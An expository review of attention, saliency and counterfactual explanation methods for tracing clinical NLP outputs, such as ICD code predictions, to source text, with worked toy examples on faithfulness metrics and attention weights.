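# Attention, saliency and counterfactual explanations for tracing clinical NLP outputs to their source text

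## What it means to trace a clinical output to its source text

Clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP) uses computer models to read what clinicians write about patients, such as admission notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. Some models assign billing codes to a hospital stay, and others estimate the chance of a later event such as death or readmission. Language models now also summarize records and answer questions about them. Tracing an output means finding the words in the source text (the notes or other record passages the model received as input) that led the model to produce it. Explanation methods usually present their results as a highlight, a set of words or passages that the method marks as having led to the output.

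### The outputs and the people who check them

ICD coding assigns standard diagnosis and procedure codes, from the International Classification of Diseases, to a patient's record. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) lists billing, reimbursement, auditing and decision support among the uses of the codes. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) reports over 15,000 codes in the ninth revision and over 140,000 in the US versions of the tenth. The discharge summaries used to train its models carried about 16 codes each, but these were assigned to the summary as a whole, and nothing in the data links a code to the sentence that justifies it.

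A professional coder who reviews a proposed code needs to see the sentence that supports it. Under the national coding rules published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), a diagnosis code is based on the provider's statement that the patient has the condition, not on the clinical criteria behind the diagnosis. If the documentation conflicts, the coder must ask the provider. The rules also limit whose entries can support a code. A dietitian's entry can support a code for body mass index, but the associated diagnosis of overweight must come from the patient's own provider. Without the source sentence, the coder has to search the whole record for a particular kind of statement by a particular kind of author. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators also have an interest in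 tracing codes to their source text.

When a model predicts an outcome, no sentence in the note states that outcome, because it has not happened yet. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, give hospital readmission as an example, and argue that clinicians need to see the basis of a prediction so they can accept or reject it before acting. The clinician can look at whether the estimate rests on something about the patient, such as failing kidneys, or on an accident of how the note was written.

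Each sentence in a generated summary or answer is a claim about the patient, and the reader wants to know where the record supports it. A language model can supply a reason or a supporting quotation on request, but that text also needs checking. When Li and colleagues prompted language models to extract supporting passages from notes, the models sometimes returned wording that did not exactly match the note, and the researchers had to write a program to align it with the original. Older research on explanation paid little attention to generated summaries and answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare*, reviewed 42 papers from 2018 to 2022. Text classification, which includes ICD coding, accounted for 35 of them. Question answering was one of four minor tasks that shared five papers, and summarization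 was not listed. Attention was the most common explanation method, used in 11 papers.

Much of the evidence comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose de-identified records make up the public MIMIC collections. MIMIC-III covers intensive care from 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2016) reports 38,597 adult patients and 49,785 admissions. MIMIC-IV covers emergency and intensive care patients from 2008 to 2019. *M3*, a paper on querying the database through language models, reports about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations. Researchers must complete a training course and sign a data use agreement to use either collection.

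The codes in MIMIC-IV are an imperfect target for tracing. According to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), trained professionals assigned the diagnosis codes after reviewing signed patient notes, but the free text open to researchers consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports, with some sections removed to protect privacy. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that searched for text to support each code. It found supporting text for 78.2% of the code assignments and none for 20.6%. Where it found none, the pipeline may have missed the text, the coder may have made an error, or the text may be in a note that the public release leaves out. A model that learns to predict those codes must sometimes rely on text that does not state the diagnosis.

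### Tokens, probabilities and logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a drug name like "furosemide" may take up several tokens. A classifier is a model that chooses among a fixed set of labels, which in ICD coding are the codes. For each note, the classifier computes a probability for every code and assigns those whose probability exceeds a set threshold, so a note can receive many codes or none.

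The probability comes from a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. If z is the logit, then

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Each added point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Going from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while going from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99. Some explanation methods work with the logit because, when a model is already near certainty, a word can raise the logit substantially while barely changing the probability. Models that generate text similarly compute a score at each step for every token that could come next.

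Three families of methods try to connect such scores to the words of a note. Attention methods use the model's internal attention weights, which set how much each position in the text contributes to a weighted sum. Many coding models compute a separate set of weights for every code. Saliency methods score each token's influence on one output. Some use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as the token's numerical representation changes, and others alter the input and record how the output changes. Counterfactual methods look for a small edit to the source text that changes the output, such as deleting a phrase so that the model no longer assigns a code.

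### An invented note and a toy model

Neither the patient nor the model in this example is real. The note has four lines:

- history of heart failure
- ejection fraction 30%
- impression: heart failure
- furosemide increased

The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. In a healthy heart it is more than half, so 30% indicates that the heart is pumping weakly. Furosemide is a diuretic, a drug that rids the body of excess fluid, and doctors often prescribe it for heart failure.

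The toy model scores a single code, heart failure, by a fixed rule:

logit = −2 + 3 (if either mention of "heart failure" is present) + 1 (if furosemide is present)

The full note scores −2 + 3 + 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Either mention of heart failure adds the 3 points on its own, and having both adds no more. The ejection fraction has no effect.

That last feature has a real precedent. Before training, Mullenbach and colleagues deleted every token that contained no letters, which removed "500" but kept "250mg". An ejection fraction written as "30%" would have lost its number before the note reached any of their models.

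A toy model is useful because anyone can check an explanation of its output against a known formula. A trained network has millions or billions of parameters and no such formula that a person could read.

### Plausible, faithful, clinically sound

Suppose an explanation method highlights "ejection fraction 30%" as the reason a model assigned the heart failure code. A cardiologist would probably find this plausible, since a low ejection fraction is strong evidence of heart failure. But the explanation is unfaithful to the model, which gives that line no weight.

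Plausibility and faithfulness have fairly settled meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complain that many researchers conflate the two. As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, they describe a system with an added component trained on human-written justifications to write one for each decision. Its justifications can become very convincing without any connection to how the system made the decision. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about language models that explain their own answers, and suggests that training on human feedback may make their explanations less faithful.

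Asking experts whether a highlight looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, even though every highlight would be fictitious. Such a tool might be good enough for a clinician who only wants to know when to distrust a prediction, but it would not help anyone find out what the model relies on.

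Mullenbach and colleagues showed a physician snippets that four systems had extracted for the systolic heart failure code, without saying which system had produced which. The snippet from their attention-based model, CAML, described a leaking mitral valve, and the physician did not mark it as informative. The snippet from a much simpler logistic regression mentioned systolic dysfunction and the ejection fraction, without its value, and the physician marked it as highly informative. These ratings measure plausibility, not whether CAML relied on the valve passage. If it did, the snippet was a faithful explanation of a questionable prediction, and replacing it with a more convincing one would have hidden the problem.

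Conversely, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, note that an exact account of a model's calculation can be a long list of numbers that no clinician could interpret. In their view, an explanation can rarely be both complete and short. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

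The degree of faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly. Every test therefore depends on an assumption, such as that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Wood-Doughty and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they trained simple linear models to imitate a neural coding model and took close agreement between the outputs as evidence of faithfulness. The toy example shows how this assumption can fail. A second model that awarded 3 points for an ejection fraction under 40%, and none for the words "heart failure", would also return 0.88 on the invented note. Agreement across thousands of varied notes would be much better evidence, though still indirect.

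Comprehensiveness tests, which delete the highlighted text, and sufficiency tests, which keep only that text, share a weakness. They interpret highlights as if each part of the text contributed independently. In the invented note, the two mentions of heart failure are not independent, because the value of one depends on whether the other is there. Clinical notes are full of such repetition. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

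Clinical soundness is a separate matter because it concerns the model, not the explanation. The toy model's rule only checks whether words are present, so a note that read "no evidence of heart failure" and didn't mention furosemide would score −2 + 3 = 1, a probability of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would assign the code to a patient whose doctor had ruled the condition out. A faithful highlight on "heart failure" would look reasonable, but it would not reveal that the word "no" has no effect on the score. A highlight on furosemide would look reasonable too, but doctors also give the drug for fluid retention from kidney or liver disease. Furosemide is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a clinically valid reason for it. A faithful highlight can reveal a shortcut, but someone with clinical knowledge still has to recognize it.

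What counts as sound also depends on the task. Suppose a note records an ejection fraction of 20% and severe breathlessness but doesn't mention "heart failure" or furosemide. The toy model gives it a logit of −2 and a probability of 0.12. A cardiologist would call that a serious miss, but it is the right result under the CDC rules, because no provider has stated the diagnosis and a coder may not infer it from the measurement. Plausibility also depends on the task. In the original note, a coder should prefer a highlight on "impression: heart failure", while a cardiologist might prefer one on the ejection fraction. An expert's approval of a highlight therefore means little unless we know which expert gave it and for what task.

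## Testing a highlight by removing or keeping text

Researchers usually test whether a highlight is faithful by changing the text and running the model again. If the highlighted words drove the output, the probability the model assigns to that output should fall when those words are removed and stay high when only those words remain. The test works for any kind of highlight, whether it came from attention weights, saliency scores or a person's guess.

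### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave these two checks the definitions that later work widely uses. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. It includes film reviews and articles on clinical trials, but no patient notes. If p is the model's probability for one output, such as one billing code, then

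comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(full text without the highlight)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlight only)

A high comprehensiveness score is good. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the highlight alone produces nearly the same probability as the whole text. Either score can be negative if the altered text makes the model more confident.

The toy model gives the invented heart failure note a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Suppose a highlight covers only the first mention of "heart failure". Deleting it changes nothing, because the second mention still earns the full 3 points, so comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only that mention gives a logit of −2 + 3 = 1 and a probability of 0.73, so sufficiency is 0.15. The same arithmetic for other highlights gives:

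| Highlight | p without it | Comprehensiveness | p with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one mention of "heart failure" | 0.88 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| both mentions | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| furosemide | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| ejection fraction 30% | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The ejection fraction, which the toy model doesn't use, correctly scores badly on both measures. But on comprehensiveness alone, it ties with a single mention of the diagnosis. Furosemide scores better than the single mention on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency. Both results are correct, because one mention is enough to produce most of the probability, but the model can produce it without that particular mention. Removing furosemide lowers the probability, though furosemide alone would not produce the code.

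Clinical notes are prone to this kind of reversal because they often repeat information. A discharge summary can name the same diagnosis in the history, the account of the hospital stay and the list of discharge diagnoses. If a model needs only one of five mentions, removing a highlight that covers four of them doesn't change the prediction, so the highlight gets a comprehensiveness of 0. If a drug appears only once, removing that mention leaves no other for the model to use. Comprehensiveness can therefore favor a shortcut that appears once over a diagnosis that appears five times, even when the diagnosis adds more to the logit.

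Because the probability barely changes when a model is already near certainty, a low comprehensiveness score can mean that the highlight had little influence or that the model had plenty of other evidence.

### Averaging over highlight sizes

Many methods score every token but don't specify how many to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues first used the average length of the passages that people had marked in each dataset. They also removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn, which in a 2,000-token discharge summary would be 20, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 tokens. They then averaged the drops in probability, including a first step with nothing removed. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), where the curve shows how the model's score changes as more text is removed. For sufficiency, they kept the top tokens at each percentage instead of removing them.

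Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency more finely by removing one feature at a time until none remains, starting with the highest-ranked feature for comprehensiveness and the lowest-ranked for sufficiency. Suppose each line of the invented note is one feature, and a method ranks the two heart failure lines first, then furosemide, then the ejection fraction. Removing lines from the top of the ranking produces cumulative drops in probability of 0, 0.61, 0.76 and 0.76, an average of 0.53. Removing them from the bottom produces drops of 0, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.76, an average of 0.27.

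Moving furosemide up to second place, between the two mentions, worsens comprehensiveness to 0.42 but improves sufficiency to 0.23. Averaging over sizes removes the arbitrary choice of length, but which ranking is more faithful still depends on the measure.

DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings as a baseline. On film reviews, random rankings scored 0.058 on comprehensiveness and 0.330 on sufficiency. Attention weights scored 0.129 and 0.097, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for many altered copies of a text, scored 0.187 and 0.093. On a fact-checking dataset, attention scored barely above random on comprehensiveness (0.037 against 0.034), while LIME scored 0.212.

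The articles on clinical trials produced the sharpest split between plausibility and faithfulness. Attention agreed with the human-marked passages far better than a random order did (0.506 against 0.014 on a measure of overlap), yet its comprehensiveness was −0.002. However, the model was poor at that task, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that the orderings differ little when a model performs badly overall. LIME's advantage should also be discounted somewhat, because LIME scores words by altering the text and measuring how the output changes, which is very close to what the test does. Edin and colleagues note the known criticism that a good result on such tests may partly measure how much a method resembles the test.

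### What counts as a good score

In the invented note, the best possible AOPC is 0.53, which looks mediocre on a scale that runs to 1. The four lines can be ordered in 24 ways, with scores from 0.23 to 0.53.

The highest score a highlight can reach depends on the model as well as the explanation. Edin and colleagues show this with small formulas of four on/off inputs. When a formula needs either one of a pair, as the toy model needs either mention of heart failure, no ranking can score above 0.6 on comprehensiveness. When it needs both members of each pair, the best ranking reaches 0.925. In trained networks on short reviews, they found a typical upper limit of about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second.

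Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could get for a given model and text, and to rescale:

normalized score = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

One study compared raw and normalized scores for twelve models on reviews, news articles and sentence pairs. Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of explanation methods within a single model. On news articles, for example, the correlation between the raw and normalized comprehensiveness rankings was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods, where 1 means the same order. At least eleven published studies had compared models on raw scores. A hospital can probably use raw scores to choose the better of two explanation methods for one coding model, but it cannot use them to determine which of two coding models has the more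 faithful explanations.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Checking every removal order is impossible beyond about a dozen features, so Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. For BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, this took about ten minutes per 512-token text. The number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length, so a 2,000-token summary would need roughly 15 times as many, and each code would need its own search.

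### When the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, formally define the kind of reversal seen in the toy model. Two criteria are "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. The paper proves that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third criterion, infidelity, are rank-non-equivalent.

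Infidelity measures how well a method's scores predict the change in the model's output when words are deleted. It adds up the scores of the deleted words, compares the total with the actual change, squares the difference and averages over many deletions, so lower is better. The result depends on which deletions the tester chooses. If the tester deletes one line at a time from the invented note, the probability changes by 0 for each heart failure line, 0 for the ejection fraction and 0.15 for furosemide. An explanation that assigned 0.15 to furosemide and nothing to heart failure would then have a perfect infidelity of 0.

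The proof uses a model with four on/off inputs and an output of 20 when all four are on. Three explanations each put a different pair of inputs at the top:

| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one criterion. The example shows that reversals can happen, but the paper contains no experiments, so it cannot show how often they happen in trained models.

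To explain why the criteria disagree, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight of them in a common form with three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. They conclude that the criteria don't all measure the same quantity, so better measurement could not bring them into agreement. A highlight could mean that the output depends on the marked words or that those words are enough to produce it, and one claim can be true while the other is false. They allow that some choices, such as what to put in place of deleted text, might still be matters of measurement.

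One recommendation is to choose a criterion based on what people will use the explanation for, and to publish the choice with its justification. This matters for the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the principal reasons. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's default risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits the joint effect assigns 2 points each to short history and heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would remove all 4 points.

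In medical coding, a coder who wants one sentence to justify a code is asking about sufficiency, and a single clear mention is enough. Someone who suspects that the model relies on furosemide is asking about comprehensiveness, and needs to know whether the code's probability changes when the drug is removed. Comparing the drug fairly with the diagnosis requires deleting every mention of heart failure together.

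### Notes with holes in them

All of these scores come from running a model on text with words removed. Deleting "heart failure" from the third line of the invented note leaves a bare "impression:", and a sufficiency test may reduce a long summary to a few disconnected words. The training data may have contained nothing like this. If the predicted probability falls, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may have responded unpredictably to an unusual input. For example, if most training notes with a blank impression came from patients with short, uneventful stays, the model could lower its estimate because of the blank itself.

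Edin and colleagues distinguish the objection that altered text looks like nonsense to people from the objection that it is unlike the model's training data. Only the second bears on faithfulness. Their normalization does not address it, because the upper and lower limits come from running the model on the same kind of altered text.

One option is to train a new model on text with the words already removed, so that it has seen such gaps in training. DeYoung and colleagues mention an existing test, ROAR, that retrains the model for each fraction of the input it removes. But the new model isn't the one that produced the original output. If it trained without the words "heart failure", it might learn to use the ejection fraction instead, which would be little evidence of what the original model relied on.

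Another approach is to train the model to handle missing text from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a general-purpose language model from Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters. During training, a mask token replaces a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all of them, and the model learns to restore the originals. The model therefore learns to treat a mask as an unknown word. An input token's score is how much the output's logit falls when a mask replaces that token.

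Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful explanation. "Agreement" requires the scores to predict the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance, and "validity" requires the change to be of a kind included in the model's training. Masked training addresses validity but not repetition, since masking one of two interchangeable mentions would still not change the output. The developers report that a model trained this way performs within about 10% of the benchmark average for similar-sized open models, but their evidence does not involve clinical text. They recommend applying the method from the beginning of training, but say it can also work when adapting an existing model, with weaker guarantees. The second option would matter more to a hospital that already uses a coding model.

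Counterfactual methods try to avoid the difficulty by making edits that leave a natural-looking note.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Repeated mentions also cause a conflict between two reasonable requirements for methods that give each word a single number. The first is that each number equals the effect of removing that word alone, and the second is that the numbers add up to the effect of removing all the words. Removing either mention of heart failure alone has no effect, so the first requirement gives both mentions a score of 0, but the second requires their scores to total 3 logit points. Edin and colleagues use the same contradiction to question another faithfulness measure.

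*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data or a blank input. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most widely used saliency methods, have both properties.

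The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model would respond if one feature changed. They might ask whether the output depends on that feature near its present value. Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a dependence when there is one, and specificity is the worst-case chance of finding none when there is none. For any complete and linear method,

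specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Any test that detects at least 80% of real dependences has a worst-case false alarm rate of at least 80%. Deciding by coin toss, whether the coin is fair or weighted, makes the detection rate equal to the false alarm rate.

For example, suppose two models estimate the risk of death from the ejection fraction alone, and both return 0.8 at the patient's value of 30% and 0.2 at a baseline of 60%. Any complete method gives the ejection fraction a score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for both models. But if the ejection fraction fell to 25%, one model might return 0.9 and the other 0.6. A clinician cannot tell from the score whether the predicted risk would rise or fall, because the score measures the difference in output between 30% and the baseline, not how the output changes near 30%. The proof constructs such a pair of models for any two behaviors that a user might want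 to tell apart.

The theorem relies on two main assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around its present value, with part of the baseline lying outside the range of interest. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behavior near the input with simple bends elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Bilodeau and colleagues say the result would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but do not prove it. A word that is either present or absent has only two values, so the theorem does not directly cover the deletion tests in this section.

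It is also a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks than for the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested whether the scores showed which features mattered and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the experiments used text, so it is unclear how far the failure extends to clinical notes.

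Despite the theorem, the scores correctly describe a linear model, and gradients correctly show whether a sufficiently tiny change to a feature would affect the output. Most usefully, anyone who can run the model can test it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a specified dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features.

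The invented note has four lines, so there are only 16 combinations of lines to keep or remove, and running them all would show that either mention of heart failure is enough for the model to assign the code. A full discharge summary has far too many combinations to try, but it takes only one extra run to check whether the model still assigns a code when every mention of its diagnosis is removed.

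## Attention weights as highlights over clinical notes

Attention weights require no extra runs of the model, unlike deletion tests, because the model already computes them while making its prediction. A developer only has to color each word by its weight to get a highlight. This probably helps explain why attention became the most common explanation method in clinical NLP. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether the colored words are the ones that led to the output.

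### How CAML selects a snippet

CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification) has only one attention step, which makes it easier to follow than later models. Mullenbach and colleagues begin by giving each word a vector, a list of 100 numbers learned beforehand from the same collection of discharge summaries. A convolution then slides a window along the text and converts the k words in each window into a new vector:

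h_n = g(W · [x_n, …, x_(n+k−1)] + b)

Here the x's are the word vectors, W and b are learned numbers that are the same at every position, and g is a simple nonlinear function. The best configuration used k = 10, so each h_n summarizes ten neighboring words.

Every code has its own query vector, u. The model multiplies u by each h_n to get a score for that position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

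α_n = exp(u · h_n) / (sum of exp(u · h_m) over all positions m)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The model uses them to average the position vectors into a single vector v for the code, then computes the code's logit z from v:

v = α_1 h_1 + α_2 h_2 + … + α_N h_N

z = β · v + c

The logistic function then turns z into a probability. Each code also has its own vector β and number c. The data contain 8,922 codes, so one discharge summary produces 8,922 separate sets of weights. To explain a code, the program finds the position with the largest weight and displays the words there.

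Suppose, for simplicity, that each line of the invented heart failure note is one position, and that a CAML-style model gives the lines scores of 2, 0, 3 and 1 for the heart failure code. The exponentials add up to 31.2, and dividing each by that total gives the weights:

| Position | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| history of heart failure | 2 | 7.4 | 0.24 |
| ejection fraction 30% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
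| impression: heart failure | 3 | 20.1 | 0.64 |
| furosemide increased | 1 | 2.7 | 0.09 |

The program would display "impression: heart failure". That line's score is only one point above the history line's, but the softmax makes its weight 2.7 times as large.

### A large weight with a small effect

The weight is only one of two factors in what a position contributes. Because the model averages the vectors and then multiplies by β, the logit is a sum with one term per position:

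z = c + α_1 (β · h_1) + α_2 (β · h_2) + … + α_N (β · h_N)

The number β · h_n, which could be called the position's value, measures how strongly that position's vector counts for or against the code. A heatmap shows α_n and leaves out the value. Suppose the four lines have values of 2, 0, 1 and 8, and c is −1. The logit is then 0.81 and the probability 0.69. The last column gives the probability after removing one line and recomputing the softmax over the other three:

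| Position | Weight | Value | Contribution to logit | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| history of heart failure | 0.24 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| ejection fraction 30% | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| impression: heart failure | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| furosemide increased | 0.09 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

(The contributions use unrounded weights.) Furosemide has a seventh of the highlighted line's weight but contributes more. Deleting the highlighted line raises the probability because the remaining weights must still add up to 1, so furosemide's grows from 0.09 to 0.24. A coder would see a sensible snippet even though the prediction depended heavily on a shortcut.

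A trained model need not behave this badly, because training may well give large weights to the positions that have large values, but the formulas don't require it. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions several proposed fixes for attention-based explanations, including one that accounts for the size of the vector each weight multiplies.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, warn that layers after the attention step can cause a similar distortion by shrinking the effect of a heavily weighted input or magnifying that of a lightly weighted one. Their own models, which classified diabetes from Korean health survey data instead of notes, had no such layers, yet the attention weights still matched conventional effect sizes poorly. That mismatch is weak evidence about faithfulness, since an effect size describes an association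 in the data and a model may predict well without using every association.

### Encoders that mix the whole note

CAML's encoder, the part of the model that produces the position vectors, has a fixed window, which is a problem when the evidence for a code lies in two places far apart. Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020), in *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text*, give the example of a code for a personal history of prostate cancer. The words "past medical history" and "prostate cancer" both matter, but a list of other conditions separates them. Their model, LAAT, replaces the convolution with a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text word by word in both directions and updates a running summary in each direction. The vector at each word joins the two summaries, so it can reflect anything in the note, up to the limit of 4,000 tokens.

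LAAT also adds a learned transformation before the softmax. If H holds all the position vectors, the weights for all codes are

A = softmax(U tanh(W H))

where each row of U acts as the query for one code. The rest works much as in CAML, with one weighted average and one yes-or-no classifier per code.

*PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) keeps LAAT's attention but replaces the encoder with an existing transformer pretrained on biomedical or clinical text. In a transformer, each layer uses its own attention weights to update each token's vector with a weighted mixture of the other tokens' vectors. Most such models accepted only 512 tokens, while MIMIC-III summaries average about 2,000. PLM-ICD therefore cuts the note into segments, encodes each one separately, and joins the results so that the code-specific attention covers the whole note.

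Developers had a reason to keep this attention step for accuracy, whether or not it explained anything. Huang and colleagues used BERT without it and got a micro-F1 (a measure of accuracy over all pairs of notes and codes) of 40.9% on the full set of codes, compared with 57.5% for LAAT. The gap was much smaller on the 50 most frequent codes, at 65.4% compared with 71.5%.

The stronger encoders make the weights harder to interpret. In CAML, a weight applies to a window of ten words, whereas in PLM-ICD it applies to a vector that several layers have mixed with information from the rest of the segment. The vector at "failure" may include information from a "no" earlier in the sentence, or from a drug listed several lines below. A heatmap colors "failure" even if the information the model used came from another word.

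Hierarchical attention uses one set of weights to combine words into a vector for each sentence, and another to combine the sentence vectors into a vector for the document. Mullenbach and colleagues describe an earlier ICD coding model of this kind. Its final weights apply to whole sentences, which are a convenient unit for a reader, although a sentence vector may also contain information from neighboring sentences.

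Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested how much this mixing matters by comparing encoders on online reviews and questions. They set attention weights to zero one by one, largest first, until the model's decision changed. With a recurrent encoder, which covers the whole text, they often had to remove a large share of the weights. They had to remove far fewer with a convolution over nearby words, and fewer still with no encoder. They suggest that the recurrent encoder spreads information from a few telling words across many positions, so no single position matters much.

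### One physician and 100 codes

Mullenbach and colleagues drew 100 predicted codes at random. For each code, four methods each supplied a four-word snippet, plus five words on either side for context. A physician was asked to select every snippet that adequately explained the code, and could also mark a snippet as highly informative.

For CAML, the snippet came from the position with the largest attention weight. For logistic regression, it was the four-word passage whose coefficients had the largest sum. For a plain convolutional network (CNN), which has no attention and keeps only the largest value of each feature, it came from the words that produced the features that counted most for the code. The remaining method compared every four-word passage with the code's official description and returned the closest match, without using a coding model.

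| Source of snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| match with code description | 48 | 20 |
| logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| plain CNN | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues concluded that attention identifies meaningful explanations. This is a fair claim about plausibility, although a test with one physician and 100 codes cannot establish small differences between methods, and no method reached 50.

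The physician's ratings cannot show which words CAML used to predict a code. Description matching takes no information from CAML, so it would return the same snippet whichever words CAML used, yet its snippets earned about as many approvals as those chosen by attention.

The comparison somewhat favored description matching, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where no passage resembled the description at all, about 12% of the note-code pairs in the test set. If the same share of the sample had counted as failures, description matching's 48 approvals would have fallen to about 42. Attention would then have come out slightly ahead, but 42 approvals would still be a lot for a method that doesn't use the model.

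For one code in the evaluation, an aneurysm of an abdominal artery, CAML and logistic regression selected the same snippet, about a procedure to block a "right hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm". The physician marked both copies as informative. The snippet is better supported as an explanation of the logistic regression prediction, because it follows directly from the coefficients that produce that prediction, while CAML's attention weights are only one factor in its prediction.

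### The clinical test of 2019

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, directly tested the link between attention weights and predictions. Their models used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had (phenotyping). The models also predicted readmission for complications after hip or knee surgery, using the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Each model used one of three encoders: a bidirectional LSTM, a convolution, or a simple projection that transforms each word's vector without using neighboring words.

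They first compared the attention weights with gradients using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the LSTM, the average tau ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 across tasks and outcomes. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.24 means that the rankings agree on 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For the simple projection, tau ranged from 0.55 to 0.89.

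This difference is consistent with the mixing explanation, since each vector in the projection model contains only one word. All the correlations were statistically significant, but that is weak evidence of agreement when the average note has thousands of tokens. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are not a gold standard either, so low agreement shows that at least one of the two rankings is a poor guide to importance, but not which one.

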